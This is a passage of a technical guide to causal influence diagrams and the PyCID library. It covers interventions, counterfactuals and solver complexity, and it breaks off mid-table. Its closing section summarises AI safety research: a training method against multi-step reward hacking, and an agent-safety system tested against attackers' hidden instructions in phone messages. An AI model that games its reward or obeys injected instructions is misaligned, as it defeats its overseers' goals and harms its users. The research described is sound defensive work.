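The following code computes the unannounced version:

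```python
game = pycid.MACID(
    [('T', 'D1'), ('T', 'U1'), ('T', 'U2'), ('D1', 'D2'),
     ('D1', 'U1'), ('D2', 'U1'), ('D2', 'U2')],
    agent_decisions={1: ['D1'], 2: ['D2']},
    agent_utilities={1: ['U1'], 2: ['U2']},
)
game.add_cpds(
    T=pycid.bernoulli(0.5),
    D1=[0, 1],
    D2=[0, 1],
    U1=lambda T, D1, D2: 5*D2 - D1*(2 - T),
    U2=lambda T, D2: D2*(5*T - 2) - (1 - D2)*T,
)
for ne in game.get_ne(solver='enummixed'):
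    game.add_cpds(*ne)
    print(game.expected_utility({}, agent=1),
          game.expected_utility({}, intervention={'D1': 1}, agent=1))
```

Here `T` is 1 for a hard-working worker, `D1` is 1 for going to university and `D2` is 1 for a job offer. The loop should print five lines, one for each extreme point of the three families. Two of the lines start with 5, and one of these ends with −1.5 and the other with 3.5. These last two values are the ends of the range because the worker's payoff is linear in $q$.

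For the announced version, the worker's choice becomes a chance node with no arrow from temperament. Only the hiring system still has a decision, so a single-agent diagram is enough:

```python
announced = pycid.CID(
    [('T', 'U1'), ('T', 'U2'), ('D1', 'D2'),
     ('D1', 'U1'), ('D2', 'U1'), ('D2', 'U2')],
    decisions=['D2'],
    utilities=['U2'],
)
announced.add_cpds(
    T=pycid.bernoulli(0.5),
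    D1=pycid.bernoulli(1),
    D2=[0, 1],
    U1=lambda T, D1, D2: 5*D2 - D1*(2 - T),
    U2=lambda T, D2: D2*(5*T - 2) - (1 - D2)*T,
)
announced.add_cpds(*announced.solve().values())
announced.expected_value(['U1'], context={})
```

The worker's payoff `U1` is now a chance node too, because otherwise the solver would add it to the firm's payoff. The result should be 3.5. Using `bernoulli(0.5)` in the line for `D1` gives 4.25, the result for the lottery. If several agents still had decisions to make, the user would build the changed game as a `MACID` and call `get_ne` again.

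Announcing an intervention sometimes makes no difference to its effect. In the deterrence example from Vonk and colleagues, a state earns 1 if its adversary does not attack and −1 if the adversary attacks while the state is weak. In one equilibrium, the state sends an explicit threat only when it is strong, and the adversary attacks only when the state is weak. The state's expected payoff is 1 given that it sent an explicit threat, but 0 if its allies force it to send one every time. Vonk and colleagues calculate the payoff of 0 for an unannounced intervention, but an announced one would give the same result because the adversary sees the state's strength directly and learns nothing from the threat.

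### When only some agents know

Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, deal with the cases in between, where each agent knows about some changes and not others. They first prove that any intervention in a causal game is a combination of four basic operations:

- replacing the probability table or rule that determines a variable's value, possibly with different parents;
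- fixing the table or decision rule at the level where agents can respond to it;
- adding a variable;
- removing a variable.

The proof constructs a list of operations that adds every variable of the new game, removes every variable of the old one and then specifies how each agent chooses its rules. This shows that such a list exists, but it may be much longer than necessary.

The other main theorem shows that, whichever changes each agent knows about, one can arrange the operations in stages so that every agent chooses its policy when the game is exactly as that agent believes it to be. One makes the changes that the first agent knows about, lets that agent choose its policy, then reverses those changes and makes the ones the next agent knows about. Announced and unannounced interventions are the two extremes, where every agent knows about all of the changes or none of them.

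Mishra and colleagues also give an algorithm that works through the stages, fixing each agent's policy in turn. At each stage it picks one equilibrium at random, so a single run gives one possible answer. A user who wants every possible answer has to go through all the equilibria.

Their prisoner's dilemma shows why it matters who knows about an intervention. Each prisoner gets one year if both cooperate and two if both defect. If only one defects, that prisoner goes free and the other gets five years. Suppose the authorities decide to free both prisoners if both cooperate, but tell only Alice. Mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium in the game as Alice sees it, so she might cooperate or defect. Bob, who doesn't know about the change, still defects. If Alice picks either action with equal probability, the more lenient rule raises the expected total sentence from 4 years to 0.5 × 5 + 0.5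 × 4 = 4.5 years.

To reproduce this in PyCID, the user builds one model of the game as Alice sees it and another as Bob sees it, and solves both. The user then puts Alice's decision rule from her model and Bob's from his into a model with the true payoffs, and calls `expected_utility` to compute the result.

Announcing an intervention on one's own decision is a commitment. In the next example, the leader chooses a row and the follower a column, without seeing the leader's choice. The leader's payoff comes first:

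| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

Top is always better for the leader, so the follower chooses Left and the leader gets 2. If the leader publicly commits to Bottom, the follower switches to Right and the leader gets 3. If the leader is bound to Bottom but the follower does not know, the follower stays with Left and the leader gets only 1. (Mishra and colleagues give 2 for this case, but that is the payoff for Top.)

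Someone who designs rules for other agents also needs a way to compare the equilibria before and after an intervention. Mishra and colleagues use a strict test, which an intervention passes only if the worst equilibrium after it is at least as good as the best one before it. They apply the test to a change in the job market game that makes every worker hard-working. In the original game, the worker gets the job with probability 1 in most equilibria, but with probability 0.85 in the one where half of the hard-working workers go to university. If the change is unannounced, that 0.85 rises to 0.9. If it is announced, the worker gets the job with probability 1 in every equilibrium, so the change passes the test.

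### Counterfactual questions

A counterfactual question combines an observation of what happened with a hypothetical intervention. For example, would the medicine have helped a severely ill patient who did not get it and did not recover?

As with measuring response incentives, the probability tables are not enough. They give the recovery rate for severe patients as 50% with the medicine and 30% without it, but do not show how many would recover either way. If everyone who recovers without the medicine would also recover with it, then 30% recover either way, 20% recover only with the medicine and 50% never recover. The patient is one of the 70% who do not recover without it, so the medicine would have helped with probability 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. At the other extreme, if the medicine prevents recovery in the 30% who would recover without it, then 50% recover only with the medicine, 20% never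 recover, and the probability is 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. Both cases have the same tables and give the same answer to every question about observations or interventions.

A structural model determines the answer by making recovery an exact function of the medicine and a hidden patient type. To calculate it, the user updates the probabilities of the types given what happened, sets the medicine to its new value, and works out the result for each type.

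PyCID has no command for computing counterfactuals. Hammond and colleagues describe it as covering only observations and interventions. If a query includes both a `context` and an `intervention`, PyCID treats the context as observed after the intervention, so the result is not a counterfactual. For example, with "did not recover" as the context and the medicine as the intervention, the query would be about patients who took the medicine and still did not recover.

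A user who can write down the structural model can still get the answer by entering each source of randomness as its own chance node. If $e$ stands for the values of all the random nodes and $z$ for what happened, the expected value of $Y$ had $X$ been $x$ is

$$\sum_e \Pr(e \mid z)\;\mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid e,\, do(x)\,].$$

PyCID can compute both factors, and a short loop adds up the products. This is practical only when the random nodes have few combinations of values.

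pyAgrum has a `counterfactual` function for Bayesian networks, but it needs care. According to its documentation, the function updates only the nodes without parents. In the hospital model as entered above, recovery has a probability table instead of a hidden type, so the function should return 0.5 for this patient. That is correct only if recovering with the medicine has nothing to do with recovering without it. The user has to add the hidden types to get any other answer.

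Games raise two further problems. First, if an agent randomises, many functions could produce the same probabilities, so someone has to decide what its random choice would have been after a different observation. Hammond and colleagues assume that the agent makes an independent choice for each observation. Second, if the agents would have known about the hypothetical change, they might have played a different equilibrium. Hammond and colleagues recompute every agent's policy in this case, and also describe a method that keeps the policies that the change could not have affected.

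Even a simple counterfactual about the job market game has a range of answers. One example is what payoff a worker who did not go to university would have received if someone had sent them there unannounced. In the equilibrium where half of the hard-working workers go, a worker without a degree is hard-working with probability 1/3. University would have reduced this worker's payoff by 5/3 on average and led to a job, for a total payoff of 10/3. In the equilibria where nobody goes, the answer is $5q - 1.5$, as before. Hammond and colleagues give 3.5 as the only answer, but that answer requires an equilibrium where nobody goes and the system would hire any graduate who applied.

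## Where computation breaks down on large graphs

The examples so far have only a handful of nodes, and a laptop solves them almost instantly. Every program described here can fail on larger models, but the number of nodes is a poor predictor of failure. A chain of a thousand yes-or-no events is easy to solve, while a single node with thirty parents can fill a computer's memory. The time and memory needed depend on how many parents a node has, how much an agent observes, how densely the graph is connected and, in games, how many variables the game tree branches on.

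### Four costs that grow exponentially

A node's probability table has a column for every combination of its parents' values. A yes-or-no node with 20 yes-or-no parents has a table with $2^{20}$ columns of two entries each, or about 2.1 million numbers, and PyCID has to run the node's function about a million times to fill it. With 30 parents, the table has about 2.1 billion entries and takes up about 17 gigabytes at eight bytes per entry.

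Tables stay small as long as every node has few parents. Fox and colleagues point out that listing the probability of every combination of $n$ yes-or-no variables takes $2^n - 1$ numbers, whereas each node's table needs only one number for each combination of its parents' values. For 30 variables with at most three parents each, the tables need at most 240 numbers in total instead of about a billion.

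Sometimes the user can avoid a large table. Suppose a node depends only on how many of its 20 parents are "yes". The user can add a chain of chance nodes that keep a running count, each with the previous count and the next yes-or-no variable as its two parents. The tables then have about 6,200 entries in total, and the model's predictions stay the same.

The number of decision rules grows even faster. A decision with $k$ options and $m$ possible observations has $k^m$ pure rules, and $n$ yes-or-no variables give $m = 2^n$ possible observations. A yes-or-no decision therefore has 256 rules if the agent sees three such variables, 65,536 with four and about 4.3 billion with five. For a single decision, a solver can avoid listing the rules by choosing the best option for each observation separately. A payoff table for a game has to list them all. If two players each see five yes-or-no variables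 before making one yes-or-no choice, the table has about 4.3 billion rows and as many columns.

Perfect memory adds to the problem because each decision then has all the agent's earlier observations and choices as parents. If an agent sees one new yes-or-no fact before each of ten yes-or-no decisions, its last decision has 19 parents, and the rule for that decision has 524,288 lines, one for each combination of parent values. With twenty such decisions, the last rule has about 550 billion lines.

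The third bottleneck is exact probability calculation, where the work grows exponentially with the graph's treewidth. Finding the treewidth involves connecting every pair of nodes that share a child, ignoring arrow directions, and adding edges until every cycle of four or more nodes has a shortcut across it. If the added edges keep the largest group of mutually connected nodes as small as possible, the treewidth is that group's size minus one. The chain of a thousand events has treewidth 1, and no table in the calculation needs more than four entries. A graph containing a node with 20 parents has treewidth at least 20.

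If the treewidth is $w$ and every variable has $k$ values, the largest table has about $k^{w+1}$ entries. For a treewidth of 10, that is 2,048 entries with two values per variable and about 49 million with five. For a treewidth of 30, it is about 2.1 billion even with two values.

Finding the exact treewidth of a large graph is itself a hard problem, but fast methods give a good upper limit. *SAT-Driven Exact Treewidth via Safe Separators and Structure-Aware Encodings* (2026) compares a greedy estimate with the true value on 200 benchmark graphs of 48 to 3,706 nodes and finds that it is usually close. The true treewidths range from 6 to 908, so graphs of this size can be either trivial or hopeless. NetworkX, which PyCID already uses, includes such an estimate:

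```python
import networkx as nx
from networkx.algorithms import approximation

graph = nx.DiGraph(list(cid.edges))
width, _ = approximation.treewidth_min_fill_in(nx.moral_graph(graph))
```

The result should be 2 for the three-node grade predictor. Running this before entering any numbers is quick and can save a day of work. A solver may need larger tables than the treewidth implies, because it must compute sums and maxima in a fixed order.

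The fourth problem is the size of game trees, which grows exponentially with the number of variables they branch on, as Hammond and colleagues explain. A tree that branches on 30 yes-or-no variables has about a billion endings. PyCID builds a smaller tree that branches only on decisions and observed variables, so if those make up 12 of the 30, the tree has 4,096 endings. PyCID still has to average the payoffs over the other 18 variables, and the amount of computation this takes depends on the treewidth.

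### Tests that stay cheap

None of these problems affects the tests that use only the graph. A d-separation test takes time proportional to the number of nodes plus the number of arrows. For a game with 1,000 nodes, 5,000 arrows and 50 decisions, building the relevance graph takes 50 × 49 = 2,450 tests, or roughly 15 million elementary steps, which a laptop can easily handle. Finding nonrequisite observations, testing for incentives and checking whether an agent has sufficient recall take similarly little computation. A user can therefore analyse the incentives in a diagram that no program could solve.

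### What the complexity theorems say

Complexity theory classifies problems by how fast the worst-case computing time grows with the problem's size. A method is polynomial if that time grows like a fixed power of the size, such as its square or cube. Computer scientists usually treat problems with polynomial methods as tractable.

Mauá and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether any policy for an agent with limited memory has an expected utility above a given threshold, even if the treewidth is 2 and no variable has more than three values. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is easy to check, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding one, and such a method would also solve every other problem in NP.

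One example of this kind of diagram is a game about an urn that holds zero, one or two balls. One after another, people in separate rooms choose to add or remove a ball, without knowing how many balls there are or what the others did, and they win if the urn ends up empty. The number of balls after each turn depends only on the previous number and one choice, so the table for each turn has 18 entries. Evaluating one policy for 30 people takes a few hundred multiplications, but there are $2^{30}$ policies, about a billion. Some rules for how the urn changes are easy to handle, but the proof shows that a method that was fast for all such rules could also decide whether a list of whole numbers splits into two groups with equal sums, which is an NP-complete problem.

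The urn game becomes easy to solve if each person can see the number of balls before choosing. A program can then work backwards from the last person, computing only 30 × 3 × 2 = 180 expected utilities. Extra observations make the decision rules larger, but observations like this one can make the problem much simpler.

Games are harder still. The table lists results that Fox and colleagues proved in 2023.

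| Question | Class | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Can an agent earn more than a given amount against the others' fixed policies? | NP^PP-complete | A search for a policy in which even checking one candidate is hard |
| Is a given set of policies an equilibrium? | coNP^PP-complete | The same search, but to rule out every profitable deviation |
| What is an equilibrium, if agents can coordinate their own random choices? | PPAD-hard | An answer always exists, but finding it may take exponentially many steps |
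| Is there an equilibrium if every decision randomises independently? | NEXPTIME-hard | As hard as any problem whose solutions take exponential time to check |

The PP in the first two classes refers to questions such as whether an event has a probability above one half, which are hard to answer in a Bayesian network with large treewidth. The superscript means that the search would remain hard even if the program could answer every such question instantly.

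Only the last result proves that no polynomial method exists. The other three rest on widely believed but unproven conjectures, such as that P, the class of problems with polynomial methods, differs from NP. Because of the second result, a user who receives a set of policies from a solver can't assume that checking it will be quick.

### Which restrictions make the problems tractable

A small treewidth makes any given policy cheap to evaluate, but it does not shorten the search. With small treewidth, the first question in the table is still NP-complete and the second is coNP-complete. Several combinations of restrictions do bring polynomial methods:

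- For a single agent, small treewidth is enough if the diagram also passes Lauritzen and Nilsson's solubility test.
- An agent's best response to fixed policies is tractable if the treewidth is small and the agent has few decisions, each with few observations.
- A pure equilibrium is tractable if every agent's best response is, no decision has many observations, and the relevance graph has no cycles.
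- A correlated equilibrium in which a mediator gives each recommendation only when the agent reaches the decision is tractable if the treewidth is small and every agent has sufficient recall.

The last of these is a surprising exception, because allowing a mediator makes the problem easier. The software can find such an equilibrium by linear programming, maximising a linear function under linear constraints.

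Results for game trees look more favourable because they measure time against the size of the tree, which may already be exponentially larger than the diagram. If no player forgets anything, polynomial-time methods exist for single-player games and two-player zero-sum games. This guarantee no longer holds when players can forget. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld et al., 2023) shows that finding a forgetful player's best strategy is NP-hard even in trees of depth four with two options at each choice. For several forgetful players, *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2024) shows that deciding whether even an approximate Nash equilibrium exists would remain hard for a computer that could solve every NP problem instantly.

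All these theorems concern the worst case, so a particular large diagram may still be easy to solve. Experiments give a better idea of where solvers fail in practice.

### How far exact solvers get

Mauá and colleagues tested their exact method, which drops partial policies that can't be part of a better solution, on 1,620 random diagrams. The diagrams had 5 to 50 decisions, two to four values per variable and a treewidth of at most 10. They compared their method with de Campos and Ji's mixed-integer translation and gave each 12 hours per diagram.

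The new method solved every diagram the older one did, and many more. With 50 decisions, 48 chance nodes and 52 utility nodes, it solved all 30 diagrams in half a second on average, while the older method solved only 10% of them and took about 84 minutes on those. The largest problem the new method solved had $10^{64}$ policies, compared with $10^{25}$ for the older one. In the diagrams it solved, the new method never kept more than about a million partial policies at once.

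Those diagrams gave each decision at most two observations. Raising that limit hurt performance far more than adding variables did, as the results for diagrams with only 20 decisions and 8 chance nodes show. The averages include only solved diagrams.

| Most yes-or-no observations per decision | Rules for one such yes-or-no decision | Diagrams solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 256 | 100% | 29 seconds |
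| 4 | 65,536 | 76% | 27 minutes |
| 5 | 4.3 billion | None | – |

*An efficient mixed-integer linear programming formulation for solving influence diagrams* (Terho, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer benchmark in which variables have more values. It compares three ways of turning a diagram into an optimisation problem. The first has one unknown for each combination of values of all the chance nodes and decisions. The second works with clusters of variables arranged in a tree, so its size depends on the treewidth. The third, which the paper introduces, has one unknown for each combination of decisions and observed variables and averages over everything else in advance, much as PyCID does when it builds a game tree.

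One test problem, turbine maintenance, has only nine chance nodes and two decisions, but the chance nodes are continuous quantities that the modeller has to divide into intervals. Terho and colleagues generated 50 random versions for each number of intervals and allowed each version an hour and 16 gigabytes of memory. The table gives average times with the solver's default settings.

| Intervals per quantity | Every scenario | Clusters | Observed variables only |
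|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 seconds | 0.4 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| 3 | Out of memory | 42 seconds | 3 seconds |
| 4 | Out of memory | 13 minutes (10 of 50 solved) | 49 seconds |
| 5 | Out of memory | Out of memory | 5 minutes |
| 6 | Out of memory | Out of memory | 19 minutes |

With six intervals, the first method needs about 90 million unknowns and the third about 70,000. Different solver settings cut the third method's time at six intervals to about 5 minutes but made the other two slower.

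The other main benchmark was a version of the oil wildcatter problem with several geological tests to choose from. With six tests, the new method took 10 seconds, the cluster method 13 minutes and the first method 31 minutes. With seven tests, the new method took 107 seconds and the others ran out of time. With eight, the new method ran out of memory, so it could handle only one more test than the others.

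Terho and colleagues used DecisionProgramming.jl to build the first two kinds of model. They recommend the cluster method for problems that repeat the same pattern over time, such as the pig breeder's, because extra periods then add little to the treewidth. Their own method suits problems with few decisions and many unobserved variables.

Hammond and colleagues describe the computation PyCID needs to solve a game in terms of the size of the tree, but don't give running times in seconds. Their later experiment with up to nine agents indicates how much splitting helps, but not how large a game PyCID can handle. Users can measure this on their own computer by generating models with `random_cid` or `random_macid`, keeping the limit on incoming arrows fixed, adding a few nodes at a time, and timing the solver. If each extra node multiplies the time by a constant factor, a few measurements are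 enough to predict the size at which solving will become too slow.

### Shrinking the model

Pruning dead ends and nonrequisite observations is the first thing to try, since it takes polynomial time and leaves the best expected utility unchanged. If a yes-or-no decision has five yes-or-no observations and two are useless, pruning those two reduces the number of possible decision rules from 4.3 billion to 256.

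Pruning can give a wrong answer if the agent cares about more than expected utility. Terho and colleagues warn that an observation the graph test rejects may become useful if the agent must keep the probability of a bad outcome below a limit, or if it maximises its average payoff in the worst few per cent of cases. In a game, pruning can also delete equilibria, as it did for the two players who watched an irrelevant coin.

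If the model is still too large, the user can remove links that do carry information, usually those that represent memory. The rules become smaller, and the best result can only stay the same or fall. The pig breeder lost only 2 kroner per pig by keeping no records. But Mauá and colleagues warn that removing links can make a problem harder to solve, because the solver may no longer be able to work backwards from the last decision. The opposite approach is to let the agent see something that makes its earlier history irrelevant, like the number of balls in the urn. This can make the problem easy to solve, but if the real agent can't see it, the answer is only an upper limit on what the agent could earn.

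Merging values is the next option. On the turbine problem, going from six intervals to three cut the new method's time from 19 minutes to under 3 seconds, because the nine quantities then have $2^9 = 512$ times fewer combinations. Merging can reduce accuracy, as in the wear sensor example. Merging two readings of a sensor is harmless if the best option is the same after both and the reading affects only the decision. It therefore makes sense to use fine intervals near the point where the best choice changes and coarse ones elsewhere.

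Poker programs combine merging with forgetting. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues explain that a program that forgets unimportant details of the past can use a more detailed model of the present. Forgetting was a key part of the first programs to beat the best humans at no-limit Texas hold'em. But the simplified game may have no Nash equilibrium in independent random choices, and a good policy for it may be weaker in the real game.

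Splitting a game into subgames makes the trees smaller without changing the model. Twelve yes-or-no decisions give a tree with 4,096 endings, but if they form four independent groups of three, and nobody observes anything else, the four trees have only 32 endings in total. This method misses Nash equilibria that are not subgame perfect, which matters if the aim is to find out whether empty threats could work. If all the decisions depend on one another, the user can fix some agents' decision rules and optimise the rest, but the result is only a best response to assumed behaviour.

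### Settling for an approximate answer

Approximation comes with a guarantee only under certain conditions. Mauá and colleagues prove that if the treewidth and the number of values per variable are both limited, a program can get within any chosen percentage of the best expected utility in polynomial time. Their method groups partial policies whose results differ by at most a small factor and keeps one from each group. If there are $m$ steps and the error allowed overall is $\epsilon$, the factor at each step is $1 + \epsilon/(2m)$, because

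$$\left(1 + \frac{\epsilon}{2m}\right)^m \le 1 + \epsilon.$$

The percentage applies to payoffs rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so a small percentage can be a large loss in the original units. For an agent whose payoffs run from −1000 to 1, a 1% error is about 10 units, so a policy that meets the guarantee could earn −9 when the best policy earns 1.

In the experiments, the approximate method was usually slower than the exact one because grouping the partial policies took more time than it saved. With an allowed error of 10%, it solved six diagrams that the exact method could not finish in 12 hours and failed on two that the exact method solved. With an allowed error of 1%, the figures were five and fourteen.

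Mauá and colleagues show that, if there is no limit on the number of values a variable can take, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the maximum expected utility unless P equals NP. That includes single policy updating. Stopping a mixed-integer solver early is safer because it reports an upper bound on the maximum, which shows how far its current solution could be from optimal.

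Sampling avoids the treewidth problem if the policy is fixed. A program draws random cases by following the graph's arrows, then averages their payoffs. For a payoff between 0 and 1, the standard error after 10,000 cases is at most 0.005, whatever the graph's structure. Sampling works poorly for questions about rare observations. If only one case in a thousand has the observation, 10,000 cases provide about ten useful ones.

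The last resort is to learn a policy by simulation. The user writes the model as an ordinary program, which needs no tables because it can call each node's function directly. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then improves a policy by trial and error. The algorithm can represent the policy with a neural network or another compact formula instead of a list of rules, so it can handle far more observations than an exact solver.

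However, the user usually cannot tell how good the policy is. The two-decision example, with payoffs of 2 for choosing 0 twice and 3 for choosing 1 twice, shows how learning can go wrong. Suppose the algorithm adjusts the probability of choosing 1 at both decisions at once, in small steps that raise the expected payoff. If both probabilities start at 0.5, the agent ends up choosing 1 both times and earns 3. If they start at 0.2 and 0.4, it ends up choosing 0 both times and earns 2.

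Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for forgetful agents in general, this kind of learning naturally stops at policies where the agent can't gain by changing its choice at one point while keeping its policy everywhere else. Every optimal policy meets this condition, but so do many worse ones. A learned policy is also unreliable after observations that were rare or absent in training.

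## What AI safety research has done with the software

Researchers can use a causal influence diagram in a safety paper without any software, by drawing the graph, tracing a few paths and proving a result about them. Documented uses of PyCID are rarer, and consist of worked examples, a timing test, a study of random models, and a system in which language models build diagrams while they work.

### Diagrams analysed by hand

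In the 2021 paper that introduced PyCID, Fox and colleagues cite earlier studies that used causal influence diagrams for AI safety. Some compared proposals for building safe general AI, some dealt with reward tampering (an agent interfering with the process that sets its reward), and one examined how learning algorithms behave when someone modifies their actions. The work on safety proposals and reward tampering first appeared in 2019, too early to have used PyCID's first public release in 2021. Fox and colleagues say the library could "further mature these enquiries".

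Fox and colleagues' 2023 paper on forgetful agents has a similar list for diagrams with several agents. It cites work by Ward, Toni and Belardinelli on incentives to manipulate human feedback, and *Discovering Agents* by Kenton and colleagues, on identifying agents from data. These citations show that safety researchers find the diagrams useful, but not that anyone ran software on them.

*MONA* (2025) is a recent example of analysis by hand. It proposes a training method to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent takes several steps to earn reward in a way the developers did not intend. The method trains the agent to maximise only the reward for its current step plus an overseer's approval of that step. The overseer can consider long-term consequences, but the agent has no reason to plan for later rewards.

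The paper supports this with the graphical test for instrumental control incentives. In ordinary reinforcement learning, directed paths run from an action to the next state, from there to every later state, and from each state to a reward. The agent can therefore have an incentive to control all of these states. Under the proposed method, the only utility nodes for an action are its immediate reward and the approval, so the incentive stops at the next state. The written proof covers training episodes of any length, whereas PyCID's `admits_ici_list` could check only one length at a time.

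Hammond and colleagues apply the same tests to an assistance game, in which a human and a robot share a goal but only the human knows exactly what it is. They treat the earlier actions as already taken, which leaves the robot with one decision. The graph admits two incentives that a designer would want. It admits a response incentive on the human's preferences, because a path runs from them through the human's action to the robot's decision. It also admits an instrumental control incentive on the next state, because a path runs from the robot's decision through that state to the reward.

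They also adapt a measure of blame to games. It starts with how much an action raises the probability of a bad event, and is reduced if the alternative would have been worse for the agent. For the warehouse robot, moving quickly raises the probability of a breakage from 0 to 1/3. Slowing down would have been no worse for the robot, so its degree of blame is 1/3. PyCID could compute these numbers by fixing the robot's speed, but the calculation takes only a few lines on paper.

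In 2026, Friedl and colleagues were still using the diagrams this way, to precisely state a problem about AI systems that hide what they know.

### Worked examples and a timing test

An appendix to the 2021 paper on subgames by Hammond and colleagues uses screenshots of a PyCID notebook to show how to enter a game, plot it, find its pure subgame perfect equilibria and export it to Gambit. The appendix to their 2023 paper gives the code for the job market and warehouse robot games, which have five nodes each. Anyone who copies that code into a current version of PyCID has to change the class name `MAID` to `MACID` and update the function arguments.

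The nine-agent coin game from the same appendix is the largest of these examples, with nine decisions and nine utility nodes. It did produce a new result, that solving the game by subgames is a thousand times faster than solving it whole, but this result is about solvers and not about the behaviour of an AI system.

### A study of a thousand random models

PyCID's clearest contribution to a research finding is in fairness. *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* (Ashurst, Carey and colleagues, 2022) examines when a predictor's outputs differ more between two groups than the outcomes in its training data do. It defines introduced total variation as the size of the gap between the groups' average predictions minus the size of the gap between their average true outcomes.

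One of their examples is a predictor that sees only an applicant's degree and guesses whether they will pass a hiring test. Of the male applicants, 80% studied maths and 20% statistics, while for women the shares are reversed. Mathematicians pass the test 51% of the time and statisticians 49%, so the pass rates for men and women differ by only 1.2 percentage points. If the predictor earns a point for each correct guess, its best policy is to predict that every mathematician will pass and every statistician will fail. The predicted pass rates for men and women then differ by 60 points, so the predictor has introduced 58.8 points of disparity. If it instead predicts a probability and loses the square of its error, its best predictions are 0.51 for mathematicians and 0.49 for statisticians, which introduce no additional disparity.

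Ashurst and colleagues prove a graphical test for this problem. A graph admits a model in which every optimal predictor has positive introduced variation exactly when the predictor has a requisite observation that is d-connected to the sensitive attribute. For squared error and similar scoring rules, the attribute must also not already be an input to the predictor, and it must pass the test for value of information. Under such a rule, giving the predictor an applicant's gender as an input therefore removes the incentive to introduce a gap between men and women.

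Their music school example has six nodes and takes little code in PyCID. Aptitude (`M`) determines the chance of passing a final test (`Y`), which is 95% for students with high aptitude and 5% for the rest. The predictor sees only an earlier test (`T`) that is biased against women. Men with high aptitude always pass it, women with high aptitude pass it 90% of the time, and students with low aptitude pass it 5% of the time.

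```python
cid = pycid.CID(
    [('A', 'T'), ('M', 'T'), ('M', 'Y'),
     ('T', 'P'), ('Y', 'U'), ('P', 'U')],
    decisions=['P'],
    utilities=['U'],
)
early = {(0, 0): 0.05, (1, 0): 0.05, (0, 1): 1, (1, 1): 0.9}
cid.add_cpds(
    A=pycid.bernoulli(0.5),
    M=pycid.bernoulli(0.5),
    T=lambda A, M: pycid.bernoulli(early[A, M]),
    Y=lambda M: pycid.bernoulli(0.95 if M == 1 else 0.05),
    P=[0, 1],
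    U=lambda Y, P: int(Y == P),
)
cid.add_cpds(*cid.solve().values())

def gap(node):
    women = cid.expected_value([node], context={'A': 1})[0]
    men = cid.expected_value([node], context={'A': 0})[0]
    return abs(women - men)

gap('P') - gap('Y')
```

Here `A` is 1 for women. The result should be 0.05, because the predictor copies the early test and so passes 52.5% of men and 47.5% of women, although both do equally well on the final test.

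With squared error, the introduced gap is 0.04, and giving the predictor gender as an input removes it. The prediction for women who failed the early test then rises from 0.1 to 0.14, because it takes into account that some of them have high aptitude. The prediction for women who passed drops slightly, from 0.905 to 0.903, which Ashurst and colleagues say those women might consider unfair. Under right-or-wrong scoring, adding gender makes no difference here, because copying the early test result is still the best policy for both groups.

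Ashurst and colleagues tested how common the problem is on graphs where it can occur. They used PyCID's random graph generator to draw 1,000 six-node models for each version of the test, all satisfying their conditions and with random probabilities at each node. Introduced variation was above 0.01 in 20% of the models under right-or-wrong scoring and in 16% under the better-behaved scoring rules. Changing the number of nodes or the density of arrows seemed to make little difference.

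With 1,000 models, chance could move these percentages by about 2.5 points either way. Because the models are random, the percentages don't estimate how many real predictors have the problem. They do show that, when the graph allows the problem, it is neither rare nor nearly certain. Ashurst and colleagues published the code as an online notebook, which also works through their other examples.

### Measuring goal-directedness with separate code

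In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) use causal influence diagrams to define a measure of how strongly a system's behaviour suggests that it is pursuing a particular goal, but they compute it with their own code. The measure compares two predictions of the system's choices, one that assumes it pursues the goal with some degree of competence and one that assumes it chooses at random.

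For a single decision $D$ with observation $s$, the goal-based prediction is

$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d, s])}{\sum_{d'} \exp(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d', s])},$$

where $\beta$ stands for competence. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is random, and as $\beta$ grows the best option becomes almost certain. The score is the average log-probability that the prediction gives to the system's actual choices, at the most favourable $\beta$, minus the same average for a random prediction.

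Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. Its supposed utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best fit is $\beta = \ln 2$, which predicts exactly 80%. The average log-probability is $0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 = -0.50$, compared with $\ln 0.5 = -0.69$ for random choice, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and so does a mouse that always avoids it, because that behaviour is just as unlikely to happen by chance.

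Doubling every payoff does not change the score, and the score is zero for any goal the system cannot affect. MacDermott and colleagues contrast it with the method in *Discovering Agents*, which gives only a yes-or-no answer and needs a person to label some variables in advance. They also extend the score to unknown goals by searching a class of possible utility functions. Their notebook works on decision processes small enough to list every state. PyCID could compute the expected utilities for the mouse, but it has no function for the fitting step.

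### Language models that build their own diagrams

Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, put PyCID inside a running AI system. Unusually, none of them helped write the library. Ecosyste.ms lists only one code repository and no published packages that depend on PyCID. Their paper also seems to be the only study so far in which language models build diagrams through PyCID.

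The system works with agents that run code or operate a phone. Before a task starts, a language model receives the user's instruction and a list of possible actions. It builds a diagram by calling functions that add nodes and arrows, each with a written description. Another function checks the graph for faults such as cycles and disconnected parts. The system converts the diagram to text and adds it to the agent's prompt. Before each action, the agent has to identify the node it has reached and discuss what would be helpful and what would be risky. After each action, the language model can add any new danger to the diagram.

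Hahm and colleagues compared the diagram with a prompt that simply tells the agent to consider safety. On 35 risky phone tasks, GPT-4o refused 80% with the diagram and about 26% with the safety prompt. The table gives results for all four models on two other tests, one of 4,050 requests to run or write harmful code and one of ten phone tasks in which an attacker has hidden instructions in a message or post.

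| Model | Harmful code refused: safety prompt | Harmful code refused: diagram | Hidden attacks stopped: safety prompt | Hidden attacks stopped: diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
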